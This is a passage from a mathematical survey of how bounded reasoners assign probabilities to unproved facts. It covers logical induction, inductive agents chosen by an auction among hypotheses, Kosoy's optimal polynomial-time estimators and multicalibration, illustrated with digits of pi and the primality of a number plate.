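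A trader has time to compute the $n$-th digit of pi on day $n$, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. In the usual version of the function, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a power tower of seven twos, minus 3. If no efficient method with access to the market's prices can predict these digits, the price of "this decimal digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

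To see why, suppose that the price of $\phi_n$ falls below $p - \varepsilon$ infinitely often. A trader can buy when the price is that low, provided it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. The amounts it buys are themselves a divergent weighting generable from the market, so in the long run a fraction $p$ of its shares pay a dollar. It pays at most $p - \varepsilon/2$ for each share, so once it has made enough purchases its net worth is at least

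$$-1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \times (\text{number of shares bought}),$$

which grows without limit. With $p = 0.1$ and a price of at most 8 cents, a thousand shares cost at most 80 dollars and pay about 100. If the price is too high infinitely often, a trader profits by selling instead. The cap on unsettled shares keeps the risk bounded, but the trader may have to wait a very long time between purchases.

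A sequence made up entirely of theorems has frequency 1 under every weighting, so its prices approach a dollar, however long the proofs are.

### Frequencies that never settle

Some sequences have no limiting frequency, even though one half is clearly the right probability for each term. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one, which they call *clusters*, from blocks of sentences whose sizes are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the $k$-th block is true if the decimal digit of pi at position $\text{Ack}(k,k)$ is even, and false if it is odd.

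Counting from the decimal point, the third digit of pi is 1, the seventh is 6 and the 61st is 5. So the first sentence is false, the next ten are true and the hundred after that are false.

| After block | Sentences so far | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 11 | 91% |
| 3 | 111 | 9% |
| 4, if the digit is even | 1,111 | 91% |
| 4, if the digit is odd | 1,111 | 1% |

Each block contains about 90% of all the sentences up to its end, so the share of true sentences keeps swinging as long as both kinds of digit keep appearing. The sequence is not pseudorandom for any $p$. A reasoner that gives every sentence a probability of one half will look badly calibrated at the end of every block, but it has made no avoidable mistake.

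The remedy is to limit the total weight on sentences that come close together. Let $f$ be a function with $f(n) > n$ that is not too slow to compute. A weighting is *$f$-patient* if its total weight from day $n$ to day $f(n)$ never exceeds some constant. With $f(n) = 10n$, this stretch always covers the rest of the current block, so no block can get more than a fixed amount of weight. A patient weighting might count only the first sentence of each block, and so use only one digit per block. If the parities behave like coin tosses, the frequency of truths tends to one half under every patient weighting.

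Garrabrant and colleagues proved that prices still approach $p$ if, for some $f$, the frequency is $p$ under every $f$-patient weighting generable from the market. This holds because the trader that profits from wrong prices can be made as patient as necessary. So the price of the $n$-th sentence in clusters approaches 50 cents, provided the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

The same theorem allows the probability to vary from one sentence to the next. Suppose the odd-numbered sentences each claim that some remote decimal digit of pi is a 7, and the even-numbered ones that some remote binary digit is a 1. About 30% of all the sentences would be true, but a rule that selects every second sentence would find 10% or 50%. Under the broader definition, the sequence is pseudorandom with varying probabilities $p_i = 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, \dots$ if

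$$\frac{w_1(p_1 - x_1) + \dots + w_n(p_n - x_n)}{w_1 + \dots + w_n} \to 0$$

for every $f$-patient weighting generable from the market. The price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ then gets ever closer to $p_n$. The probabilities $p_i$ may themselves depend on market prices.

### Calibration and bias

Logical inductors are also well calibrated on sequences that aren't pseudorandom. If the price of $\phi_n$ is close to 80 cents on infinitely many days, the frequency of truths on those days comes close to 80% infinitely often. If that frequency converges, it converges to about 80%.

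Garrabrant and colleagues note that calibration is easy to fake. If only 70 of the 100 statements to which a reasoner gives 80% are true, it can add 50 obvious truths at 80% and reach 120 out of 150. They therefore prove a stronger property, the absence of detectable bias. For every divergent weighting generable from the market, the weighted average of price minus truth,

$$\frac{w_1(P_1(\phi_1) - x_1) + \dots + w_n(P_n(\phi_n) - x_n)}{w_1 + \dots + w_n},$$

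comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit is zero. Here $P_i(\phi_i)$ is the price of the $i$-th sentence on day $i$. If a simple weighting could pick out the obvious truths, it would expose the reasoner that added them.

This guarantee is weak when sentences come in clusters. With every price at 50 cents, the average is about $-0.41$ after the second block and about $+0.41$ after the third. It passes through zero in between and will keep doing so if the digits keep changing parity, which is enough to satisfy the theorem. The average does converge to zero if the weighting leaves enough time for feedback, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can work out whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up.

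### Agents that have to choose

To choose between actions, an agent needs not only good probabilities but also knowledge of what would happen if it took each action, and it never finds out about the ones it doesn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that using a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise expected reward fails for this reason, unless the agent sometimes acts at random. They don't think rationality should require randomness, so they define *boundedly rational inductive agents* differently.

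In each round $t$, such an agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one and states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward. It then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is an algorithm that also recommends an option each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. The average of $e_t - r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds is at most zero in the limit.
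- It covers every hypothesis in a given class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking its recommended option in some rounds. The sum of $r_t - h_t$ over those tests must go to minus infinity as the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis.

An agent can therefore keep ignoring a hypothesis's attractive promises only if the hypothesis keeps breaking them. The promises also protect against biased tests. Suppose the options are sure payments of different sizes, and one hypothesis always takes the largest. If the agent tests it only in rounds where every payment is small, its average reward will be lower than that of a worse hypothesis tested in better rounds. But the hypothesis can promise exactly the largest payment in each round and always keep that promise.

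### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so one that loses its wealth in a run of bad luck can bid again.

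In one example, an agent in round $t$ can take either a sure payment $x_t$, which is always 0.4, or the value of the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi. There are three hypotheses: the safe one takes the sure payment and promises 0.4, the modest one takes the digit and promises 0.49, and the boastful one takes the digit and promises 0.8. Each starts with 2 units. The table leaves out allowances.

| Round | Position in pi | Digit | Highest bid | Wealth: safe | Wealth: modest | Wealth: boastful |
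|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | boastful, 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | boastful, 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | modest, 0.49 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | modest, 0.49 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | modest, 0.49 | 2.00 | 1.53 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | modest, 0.49 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 0.40 |

The boastful hypothesis soon can't bid enough to win. The modest one gains 0.01 per round on average, as long as half the digits are ones. If the sure payment were 0.6, the safe hypothesis would outbid the modest one every time.

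Any agent that meets the two conditions must learn the same behavior. The safe hypothesis never breaks its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate is at least $x_t$. Now suppose the agent can't predict the digits, and consider a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises $1/2 - \varepsilon$. About half of the digits in its tests are ones, so it earns more than it promises. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, then, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $1/2 - \varepsilon$. Because the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must be at least the average of $\max(1/2, x_t)$. Since it can't predict the digits, it can earn this much only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the sure payment when $x_t$ is above it, with exceptions too rare to affect the average. The agent therefore switches at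 one half, which is its probability, in Savage's sense, that the digit is 1.

### What the digits have to satisfy

The argument needs a precise version of "can't predict". Oesterheld and colleagues use a form of Mises–Wald–Church stochasticity with a time limit, in which the payoffs $y_t$ may have different means $\mu_t$. As printed, their definition requires the sum of $y_t - \mu_t$ over the selected rounds to converge to zero. No sequence of binary digits meets this requirement with mean one half, because every new term moves the sum by one half. Their proof divides the sum by the number of tests so far, so the definition should do the same:

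$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{|S_T|} \sum_{t \in S_T} (y_t - \mu_t) = 0,$$

where $S$ is any infinite set of rounds that a rule can select within the time limit, using the information available, and $S_T$ contains its members up to round $T$. With a constant mean, this is ordinary time-bounded stochasticity. The time limit also removes the difference between total and partial rules, since every rule has to answer in time.

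Their fourth theorem concerns an agent that runs in time $O(h(t))$ and covers all efficiently computable hypotheses. Suppose one option is available every round, and its payoffs in the rounds when the agent takes it are stochastic for rules that also run in time $O(h(t))$, with efficiently computable means $\mu_t$. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the $\mu_t$.

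The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $\mu_t - \varepsilon$. If the agent rejected the hypothesis infinitely often, it would have to test it infinitely often. The agent can compute the set of tests within its time limit, so the payoffs in the tests average out to the means. These payoffs exceed what the hypothesis promises by $\varepsilon$ per test on average, so its record can't go to minus infinity.

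Nobody has proved that the $2^t$-th digits of pi satisfy this condition for an agent with time polynomial in $t$.

### Small winnings that never stop

A bookmaker who knows a Ville sequence, which at every point has had at least as many ones as zeros, could offer the agent a choice each round between a sure 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 if the next term is 0. An agent that always chose the ticket would receive less than one that always took the sure 0.5, and the difference would be half the lead of ones over zeros. This loss can grow forever, but the average loss per round tends to zero. The agent's two conditions don't prevent the loss, because both concern long-run behavior and the ban on overestimation applies only to averages.

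An appendix by Oesterheld and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that no time-bounded martingale wins without limit on the payoffs, which excludes Ville's sequences. It concludes that the agent averages at least one half, the same guarantee that the fourth theorem gives for stochastic payoffs with mean one half. In the proof, if the agent's average fell short by a fixed amount, its tests would contain too many zeros infinitely often, and a gambler could win exponentially fast by betting on them. Stochasticity already rules out winnings that fast, so the stronger assumption isn't needed.

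The auction limits losses much more tightly than the two conditions do. Since wealth never becomes negative, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total of all allowances. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis number $i$ an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$, starting after round $i$. These allowances total at most about 22 units over the first million rounds. If the first hypothesis on the list takes the sure 0.5 and promises exactly that, it has enough wealth to cover its full bid from the third round. The agent's total reward over a million rounds is then at least 500,000 minus 25, whatever the bookmaker does. For comparison, chance typically shifts the number of heads in a million fair coin tosses by about 500.

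Logical induction directly limits a trader's total winnings, so how it handles a Ville sequence depends on how quickly the deductive process settles sentences. Suppose it settles each one the next day, and the truth values form a Ville sequence in which the lead of true sentences over false ones grows without limit. If the price stayed at exactly 50 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day, because its net worth would never fall below minus 50 cents and would grow without limit. The prices must therefore rise above 50 cents often enough to offset the lead. They can do this and still converge to 50 cents, because the lead per day tends to zero. But if sentences take longer and longer to settle, the trader's unsettled shares pile up and its risk has no limit. To limit that risk, it would have to skip most of the sentences, and the ones it bought might show no lead.

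### When the agent has more time than the tests

The generalised Benford test penalised a machine for using extra time to settle a sentence. *Logical Induction* avoids this by defining pseudorandomness with selection rules that can use the market's prices. If the market prices true sentences close to a dollar and false ones close to zero, a rule that puts its weight on sentences priced above 50 cents will select almost only true sentences. The sequence then isn't pseudorandom relative to that market, so the theorem doesn't require the price to approach $p$.

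Neither kind of reasoner can run as fast as the algorithms it learns from. If a trader could compute the market's prices in polynomial time, it could work out whether "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true and trade accordingly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for their agents. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so would not cover it.

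The difference in speed means that the time limit in the fourth theorem has to be the agent's. Suppose the $2^t$-th digits of pi are unpredictable to the hypotheses, which have only polynomial time, but the agent has enough time to compute them. In a tenth of all rounds, the agent takes the digit when it is a 1. In nearly all the others, it takes the sure payment of 0.3. Its average reward is 0.37, and its estimate is always 0.32. When a hypothesis recommends the digit and promises more than 0.32, the agent tests it only in a few rounds where the digit is 0, so the hypothesis's record keeps getting worse. A hypothesis that promises more than 0.32 from the sure payment loses at least 0.02 per test.

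This agent meets both conditions, although it would earn 0.5 by always taking the digit and 0.65 by making full use of what it knows. It has used its extra time to arrange unfair tests. The theorem excludes this case because the digits aren't stochastic for rules with as much time as the agent. The auction limits the problem because it needs little more time than the hypotheses. It can run in time $O(g(t)q(t))$, where $O(g(t))$ is the time limit for the hypotheses and $q$ can grow as slowly as we like, provided it can be computed quickly.

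### Guarantees without a deadline

None of these results constrains what a reasoner believes on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could price every sentence at zero for the first billion days and still meet the definition.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to settle near a dollar. Suppose an algorithm could give us, for every theorem and every $\varepsilon$, a day after which the theorem's price stays above $1 - \varepsilon$. To find out whether a sentence is provable, we could search for a proof while checking whether its price is ever $1 - \varepsilon$ or lower after the day given for that $\varepsilon$. If the sentence is provable, we eventually find the proof. If it isn't, a logical inductor's price for it converges to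 less than a dollar, so the price eventually fails one of these checks. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do for theories strong enough to describe computer programs.

A particular algorithm can perform much better than the definition requires, but learning in the auction can still be very slow. The digit at position $2^{332}$, close to $10^{100}$, comes up in round 332. With the suggested allowances, only the first three hypotheses on the list can have saved 0.49 units by then. The thousandth would need more than $e^{490{,}000}$ rounds, unless it made money from smaller bids. If the allowance is $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ instead, the thousandth hypothesis needs about 60 billion rounds, but the agent may then overestimate by as much as 0.003 per round over the first million rounds.

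Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but practical programs that combine many predictors use the same basic idea. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a market of simple traders might likewise work in a limited area of mathematics, but say this is untested. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with added randomness could be used to build their agents, and ask whether their conditions could be strengthened to make beliefs coherent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as a way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

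For a single digit, the comparison with other methods matters more than the limit. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls logical inductors inductive because they give more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. A reasoner with no such record must base its first estimate on something else, such as an argument about how the quantity arises.

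## 2016 to 2026: estimators judged over many questions

Logical induction guarantees nothing by any particular day. Another approach, from average-case complexity theory, draws questions at random from a distribution instead of using a single infinite sequence, and measures how far the stated probabilities are from the truth. Some of its guarantees hold for a finite number of questions with a known margin of error.

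Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a car passing with the number 7614829 on its plate. A friend who has had no time to test the number offers ten-to-one odds that it isn't prime. About 6% of numbers near this size are prime. A quick check shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, which raises the chance to about 24% (Kosoy gets 22% because of rounding). The bet breaks even at a probability of 1 in 11, so it is worth taking, even though the number is not in fact prime ($271 \times 28{,}099$).

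This bet takes a known amount of time to settle, but nobody knows how long it would take to settle whether odd perfect numbers exist, and the usual axioms can't decide the continuum hypothesis. Kosoy therefore considers only questions that come with a distribution, instead of trying to give probabilities to every sentence of logic.

### The best score in polynomial time

For each size $k$, let $\mathcal{D}^k$ be a distribution over questions, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator $P$ reads $x$ and states a probability in time polynomial in $k$. Kosoy judges it by the average of $(P(x) - f(x))^2$, which is called the *Brier score*. A probability of 0.3 costs 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no. If the answer is yes with probability $q$, someone who states $p$ has an expected cost of

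$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$.

$P$ is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every polynomial-time rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k)$$

for some negligible function $\varepsilon$. So $P$ needn't be accurate, as long as no efficient rival is noticeably more accurate.

For a hard-core bit, always answering one half is optimal and scores 0.25. If another estimator scored 0.24, we could guess the bit by saying "1" with the probability that estimator gives. The guess would be wrong at most $\sqrt{0.24}$ of the time, or about 49%, which is better than is possible for a hard-core bit. The licence plate is not a true example, because a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime. Kosoy suggests a stricter time limit for such cases.

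### Errors that no efficient function can find

Kosoy also gives a condition on the errors themselves. For every bounded function $S$ that an efficient algorithm can compute from the question and the estimate,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x) - f(x))\,S(x, P(x))\bigr]\bigr| \le \varepsilon(k).$$

In other words, the errors are almost uncorrelated with anything that an efficient algorithm can compute.

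To see why an optimal estimator must satisfy this, suppose that $S$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and that the average above, without the absolute value, is $c$. Then $P - cS$ is also an efficient estimator, and its score is lower by at least $c^2$. If no rival beats $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$, $c$ can't be larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The value of $c$ may differ from one size to the next, so for this direction Kosoy lets algorithms use a short string of *advice*, which depends on the size but not on the question. The converse needs no advice. For any rival $Q$,

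$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P - f)^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q - f)^2\bigr] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P - f)(P - Q)\bigr],$$

and since $P - Q$ is itself an efficient function, the last term is small.

A selection rule is the case where $S$ is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Suppose it selects a share $\alpha$ of the questions, and that the average estimate among them differs from the frequency of yes answers by $d$. Shifting those estimates by $d$ would lower the overall score by $\alpha d^2$, so

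$$d \le \sqrt{\varepsilon / \alpha}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a rule that selects a tenth of the questions can find a gap of at most 0.032. For a rule that selects one question in ten thousand, the bound is 1, the largest gap possible. Unlike stochasticity, this condition gives weaker protection when a rule selects a smaller fraction of the questions. The rules can also use only the current question and its estimate, not the answers to earlier questions.

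In *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*, which uses an earlier name for the estimators, Kosoy defined an average-case analogue of irreducible patterns. A problem is irreducible with expectation $\alpha$ if the average of $(f(x) - \alpha)A(x)$ is close to zero for every efficient rule $A$ that answers 0 or 1. This means that no efficient rule can detect a systematic error in using $\alpha$ as the estimate for every question. Kosoy proved that every optimal estimator for such a problem is close to $\alpha$ on average.

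### What behaves like probability

Coherence forces a reasoner to know every digit of pi, but optimal estimators obey the usual laws of probability without knowing the answers, up to small errors. Kosoy proved several such results:

- **Calibration.** Among the questions with estimates between $a$ and $b$, the frequency of yes answers lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ of that range, where $\alpha$ is the share of questions in the group. The proof is the one above, with a rule that selects by the estimate.
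- **Additivity.** If two properties exclude each other, the sum of their estimators is an optimal estimator for "one or the other". The errors add, so their correlations with any $S$ do too.
- **Conditional probability.** Dividing the estimate for "$A$ and $B$" by the estimate for $B$ gives an optimal estimator for $A$ on questions where $B$ is true, provided $B$ is not too rare.

Independence is harder to define, since every answer is already fixed. A hard-core bit and its negation each get probability one half, but the probability that both are 1 is zero, not a quarter. Kosoy shows that multiplying the probabilities is correct if the first answer depends only on part of the question and an efficient algorithm, given that part, can generate the rest together with the second answer. Learning the second answer then doesn't help estimate the first, because the algorithm could have generated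 equivalent information. Two hard-core bits from separately drawn inputs meet this condition, so the probability that both are 1 is a quarter.

Conditional estimates can also make sense when the condition is false. If $B$ is hard enough to predict, any two optimal estimators for "$A$, given $B$" nearly agree on average over all questions, including those where $B$ is false. In ordinary logic, by contrast, anything follows from a false statement about arithmetic, so a "what if" question about one has no useful answer.

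### When an optimal estimator exists

In Kosoy's main existence theorems, the estimator receives a time budget $t$ as well as a question, because the probability it assigns to a number being prime should change once it has time to try more divisors. With enough advice, every problem then has an optimal estimator. The construction is almost trivial, because the advice is the short program that scores best within the budget. But finding that program may take enormous computation or be impossible for any algorithm.

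The theorem also requires a looser definition of "optimal". The estimator may do poorly at some budgets, as long as its total shortfall is limited on a scale where squaring the budget counts as one step. An estimator can meet this standard because the best score lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the budget grows, so repeated squaring can improve it by 0.01 or more at most a hundred times. However, the standard is too coarse to separate polynomial time from slightly longer times such as $k^{\log k}$, so if an algorithm can answer the questions in time $k^{\log k}$, their answers count as certain.

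A second theorem removes the need for extra advice when the problem is *samplable*, meaning that an efficient algorithm can draw random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. The estimator learns from these examples:

1. It sets $\ell$ to about $\log_2 t$ and draws $\ell^4$ solved questions.
2. It runs every program of at most $\ell$ bits on all of them, for $t$ steps each.
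3. It picks the program with the lowest average squared error and runs it on the new question.

With a budget of about a million, this means two million programs and 160,000 examples. The search would take about 11 years at a billion steps per second, though its running time is still polynomial in $t$.

Hard-core bits are samplable because we can choose the input first and then compute both the question and its answer. The Liouville function, which depends on a number's prime factors, is also samplable because we can quickly draw a random number along with its factorization. But nobody knows how to draw a random 333-bit position in pi together with its digit.

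Kosoy also proved that some problems have no optimal estimator without advice, including the kind of sequence that stochasticity was designed for. Suppose there is only one question for each size, such as whether the $2^k$-th binary digit of pi is 1. At every size, either the estimator that always outputs 1 or the one that always outputs 0 has zero error. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both, so it must get almost every digit right. If no efficient algorithm can do that, no optimal estimator exists. Stochasticity can still justify an estimate of one half because its definition averages over sizes, and neither constant estimator does better than that estimate in the long run.

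Kosoy mentions that Lutz's theory of time-limited betting, which does judge single sequences, seems closely related, and leaves the comparison to later work.

### Outcomes that pass for real ones

Forecasts about individual people raise a similar problem. A program may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, but the patient will either survive or not. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues consider explaining the number as a frequency among patients of the same type. This works if the program's only inputs are the tumour's shape and the patient's age, but not if the inputs include a whole genome, because then every patient is the only one of their type.

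They propose a different standard. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability for individual $x$, which may be 0 or 1 for everyone, and let $p(x)$ be the program's prediction. Draw $x$ at random and show a tester either the real outcome or the result of tossing a coin with bias $p(x)$. For a class of tests $\mathcal{A}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* if every test $A$ in the class has

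$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x, \text{real outcome}) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, \text{simulated outcome}) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

If half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient test can tell which are which, a predictor that always assigns a probability of one half passes. No such test can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits a survival program:

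| Level | What the board sees |
|---|---|
| No access | Each patient's file and an outcome |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for that patient as well |
| Oracle access | Its predictions for any other patients the board asks about |
| Code access | The program itself |

The first two levels lead back to Kosoy's condition. A test's output changes with the outcome by $S(x) = A(x,1) - A(x,0)$, so its advantage is exactly

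$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*(x) - p(x))\,S(x)\bigr]\bigr|.$$

With sample access, $S$ can also depend on the prediction, as in Kosoy's theory. The main difference is that Dwork and colleagues fix the class of tests and the tolerance in advance.

### Groups as selection rules

The two lower levels correspond to two fairness standards that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A predictor is *multi-accurate* for a class of groups if its average prediction in every group is close to the frequency of positive outcomes there. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. Dwork and colleagues proved that, for closely related groups and tests, multi-accuracy is equivalent to indistinguishability with no access and multicalibration is equivalent to indistinguishability with sample access.

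Each group in the table works like a selection rule that picks its members. The whole numbers from 101 to 200 include 21 primes. The table shows the expected number of primes in each group under three predictors. The first gives every number a 0.21 probability of being prime. The second gives 0.525 to numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and 0 to the rest. The third gives 0.75 to numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and 0 to the rest.

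| Group | Numbers | Primes | First predictor | Second predictor | Third predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 40 | 21 | 8.4 | 21 | 21 |
| Multiples of 3 | 33 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Multiples of 7 | 14 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Brier score | | | 0.166 | 0.100 | 0.053 |

The third predictor is exactly right for the first three groups, and only selecting the multiples of 7 reveals a fault. So whether 0.75 is a justified probability depends on which groups are checked, just as whether a sequence is stochastic depends on which rules are on the list.

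Multicalibration requires more. Suppose we take the 28 numbers that get 0.75 and instead give 0.9 to the lower 14 and 0.6 to the upper 14. The expected number of primes still equals the actual number in each of the first three groups, but only 10 of the 14 numbers with a prediction of 0.9 are prime, or 71%. A rule that takes the predictions as input can select these 14 numbers, which exposes the error.

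The falling scores in the last row suggest a way to construct a good predictor. The procedure starts by predicting one half for everything. Whenever a test in the class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the procedure adjusts the predictions in the direction the test indicates, which lowers the mean squared distance from the truth by more than $\varepsilon^2$. This distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 2,500 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Dwork and colleagues show that if the tests are circuits of size $s$, a predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough at the two lower levels, however complicated the truth is.

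A reasoner can also check such a predictor, whereas no finite record can show that a sequence is stochastic. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 380,000 randomly drawn questions with known answers are enough to measure the predictor's result on each of a million tests to within 0.01, with at most a 1% risk that any measurement is further off. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that the number of examples a learner needs to find a predictor depends on how varied the tests are and on the tolerance, if the learner assumes nothing about the truth or the distribution.

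The upper levels are much more demanding. A board with oracle access can use the program's answers to some questions to check its answers to others. Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for these levels too, but the predictors' size grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Under plausible assumptions about hard problems, no construction can keep the size polynomial in both the size of the tests and $1/\varepsilon$. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query those programs, not just see past predictions.

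### Every function as a set of biased coins

Recent work uses multicalibration to describe hard problems. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo proved that if small circuits often get a function wrong, it has a *hard-core set*, a sizeable set of inputs on which slightly smaller circuits do barely better than tossing a coin. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023), Sílvia Casacuberta, Cynthia Dwork and Salil Vadhan extended this result to every function with yes-or-no answers, whether or not it is hard.

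They sort the inputs into a fairly small number of pieces according to the value that a multicalibrated predictor gives each input. On each piece that isn't too rare, no test in the class can noticeably distinguish the function's values from tosses of a coin with one fixed bias. If a piece has 1,000 inputs and 300 yes answers, we can keep all 300 yes inputs and a random 300 of the others. No test in the class can then predict the answers for these 600 inputs noticeably better than half the time. An easy function has pieces with biases close to 0 or 1, so its hard-core sets are small.

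Each piece resembles an irreducible pattern. The 2015 theory applied only if such patterns exist, but here every function splits into such pieces once we fix a distribution, a finite class of tests and a tolerance. The theorem doesn't give the biases, so it doesn't establish that one half is the right probability for the digits of pi.

The same construction measures how uncertain an uncomputed fact is for a limited reasoner. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and an answer that the question determines has zero entropy once the question is known. But on a piece with bias 0.3, no test in the class can distinguish the real answers from tosses of a coin with that bias, which have about 0.88 bits of entropy each. The answers therefore have about 0.88 bits of *pseudoentropy* each. Min-entropy depends only on how often the best guess is right, which is 70% of the time here, so it gives 0.51 bits.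 Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan used multicalibration to strengthen a known equivalence between being hard to guess and having high pseudo-min-entropy.

*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves such equivalences for a broad family of entropy measures, including both of these, and shows that one predictor can serve for all of them. The predictor needs only multi-accuracy and *weight-restricted calibration*, which checks the predictions against a limited set of functions of the stated probabilities, rather than full multicalibration. The complexity of the earlier construction grows exponentially with the number of possible answers to a question, which is unavoidable for multicalibration. The new construction avoids this growth.

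### Different answers for the same number

The third predictor in the table is multicalibrated for the first three groups and gives 161 a probability of 0.75 of being prime. A predictor that also checks for divisibility by 7 is multicalibrated for the same groups, but it gives 161 a probability of 0 and gives 0.84 to each of the 25 numbers that remain. A predictor that gives 1 to every prime and 0 to every other number is multicalibrated for them too. The tests rule out many bad predictors, but they don't determine a probability for 161.

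Kosoy's estimators are more nearly unique. If $P$ and $Q$ are both optimal, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P - Q)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(P - f)(P - Q)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q - f)(P - Q)\bigr].$$

Both terms on the right are small because $P - Q$ is an efficient function and neither estimator's errors correlate with it. This argument requires tests that can run both estimators. In the construction of Dwork and colleagues, the predictor may be thousands of times larger than the tests, so the tests may be unable to compare it with a rival. Kosoy avoids this problem by allowing both the predictor and the tests any polynomial amount of time, but then the guarantee holds only as the size grows. Even then, two optimal estimators can disagree completely on sufficiently rare questions.

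The calibrated probability that a number is prime also depends on the distribution it is drawn from. Among numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, 80% of those up to 200 are prime, 75% of those between 101 and 200, and 67% of those between 150 and 170. Each percentage is a calibrated answer for 161 under that choice of range. If the range contains only 161, the only calibrated answer is 0, since $161 = 7 \times 23$.

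## Single facts without an obvious sequence, 2004 to 2026

A frequency can justify a probability only after someone has chosen which facts to count. Most questions are about one fact, which belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and stochasticity doesn't determine which class to use. An insurer faces this reference class problem with a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons, since 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For an uncomputed fact, the narrowest possible class contains only that fact, and its frequency is 0 or 1.

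### The number plate, test by test

Kosoy's number plate, 7614829, shows how the class changes as someone thinks. Since $\ln 7614829 \approx 15.85$, about one number in 15.85 is prime at this size. Half of all numbers are even, and none of those is prime here, so the share of primes among odd numbers is twice as high. For the same reason, ruling out any prime factor $p$ multiplies the share by $p/(p-1)$:

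$$\frac{1}{15.85} \times 2 \times \frac{3}{2} \times \frac{5}{4} \approx 0.237.$$

The tests so far use only the last digit and the sum of the digits. The sum is 37, which is not a multiple of 3. Further tests require long division.

| Test | Result | Share of primes in the remaining class |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.3% |
| Division by 2 | fails | 12.6% |
| Division by 3 | fails | 18.9% |
| Division by 5 | fails | 23.7% |
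| Division by 7, 11 and 13 | fails | 32.9% |
| Division by every prime from 17 to 269 | fails | about 62% |
| Division by 271 | leaves 28,099 exactly | 0% |

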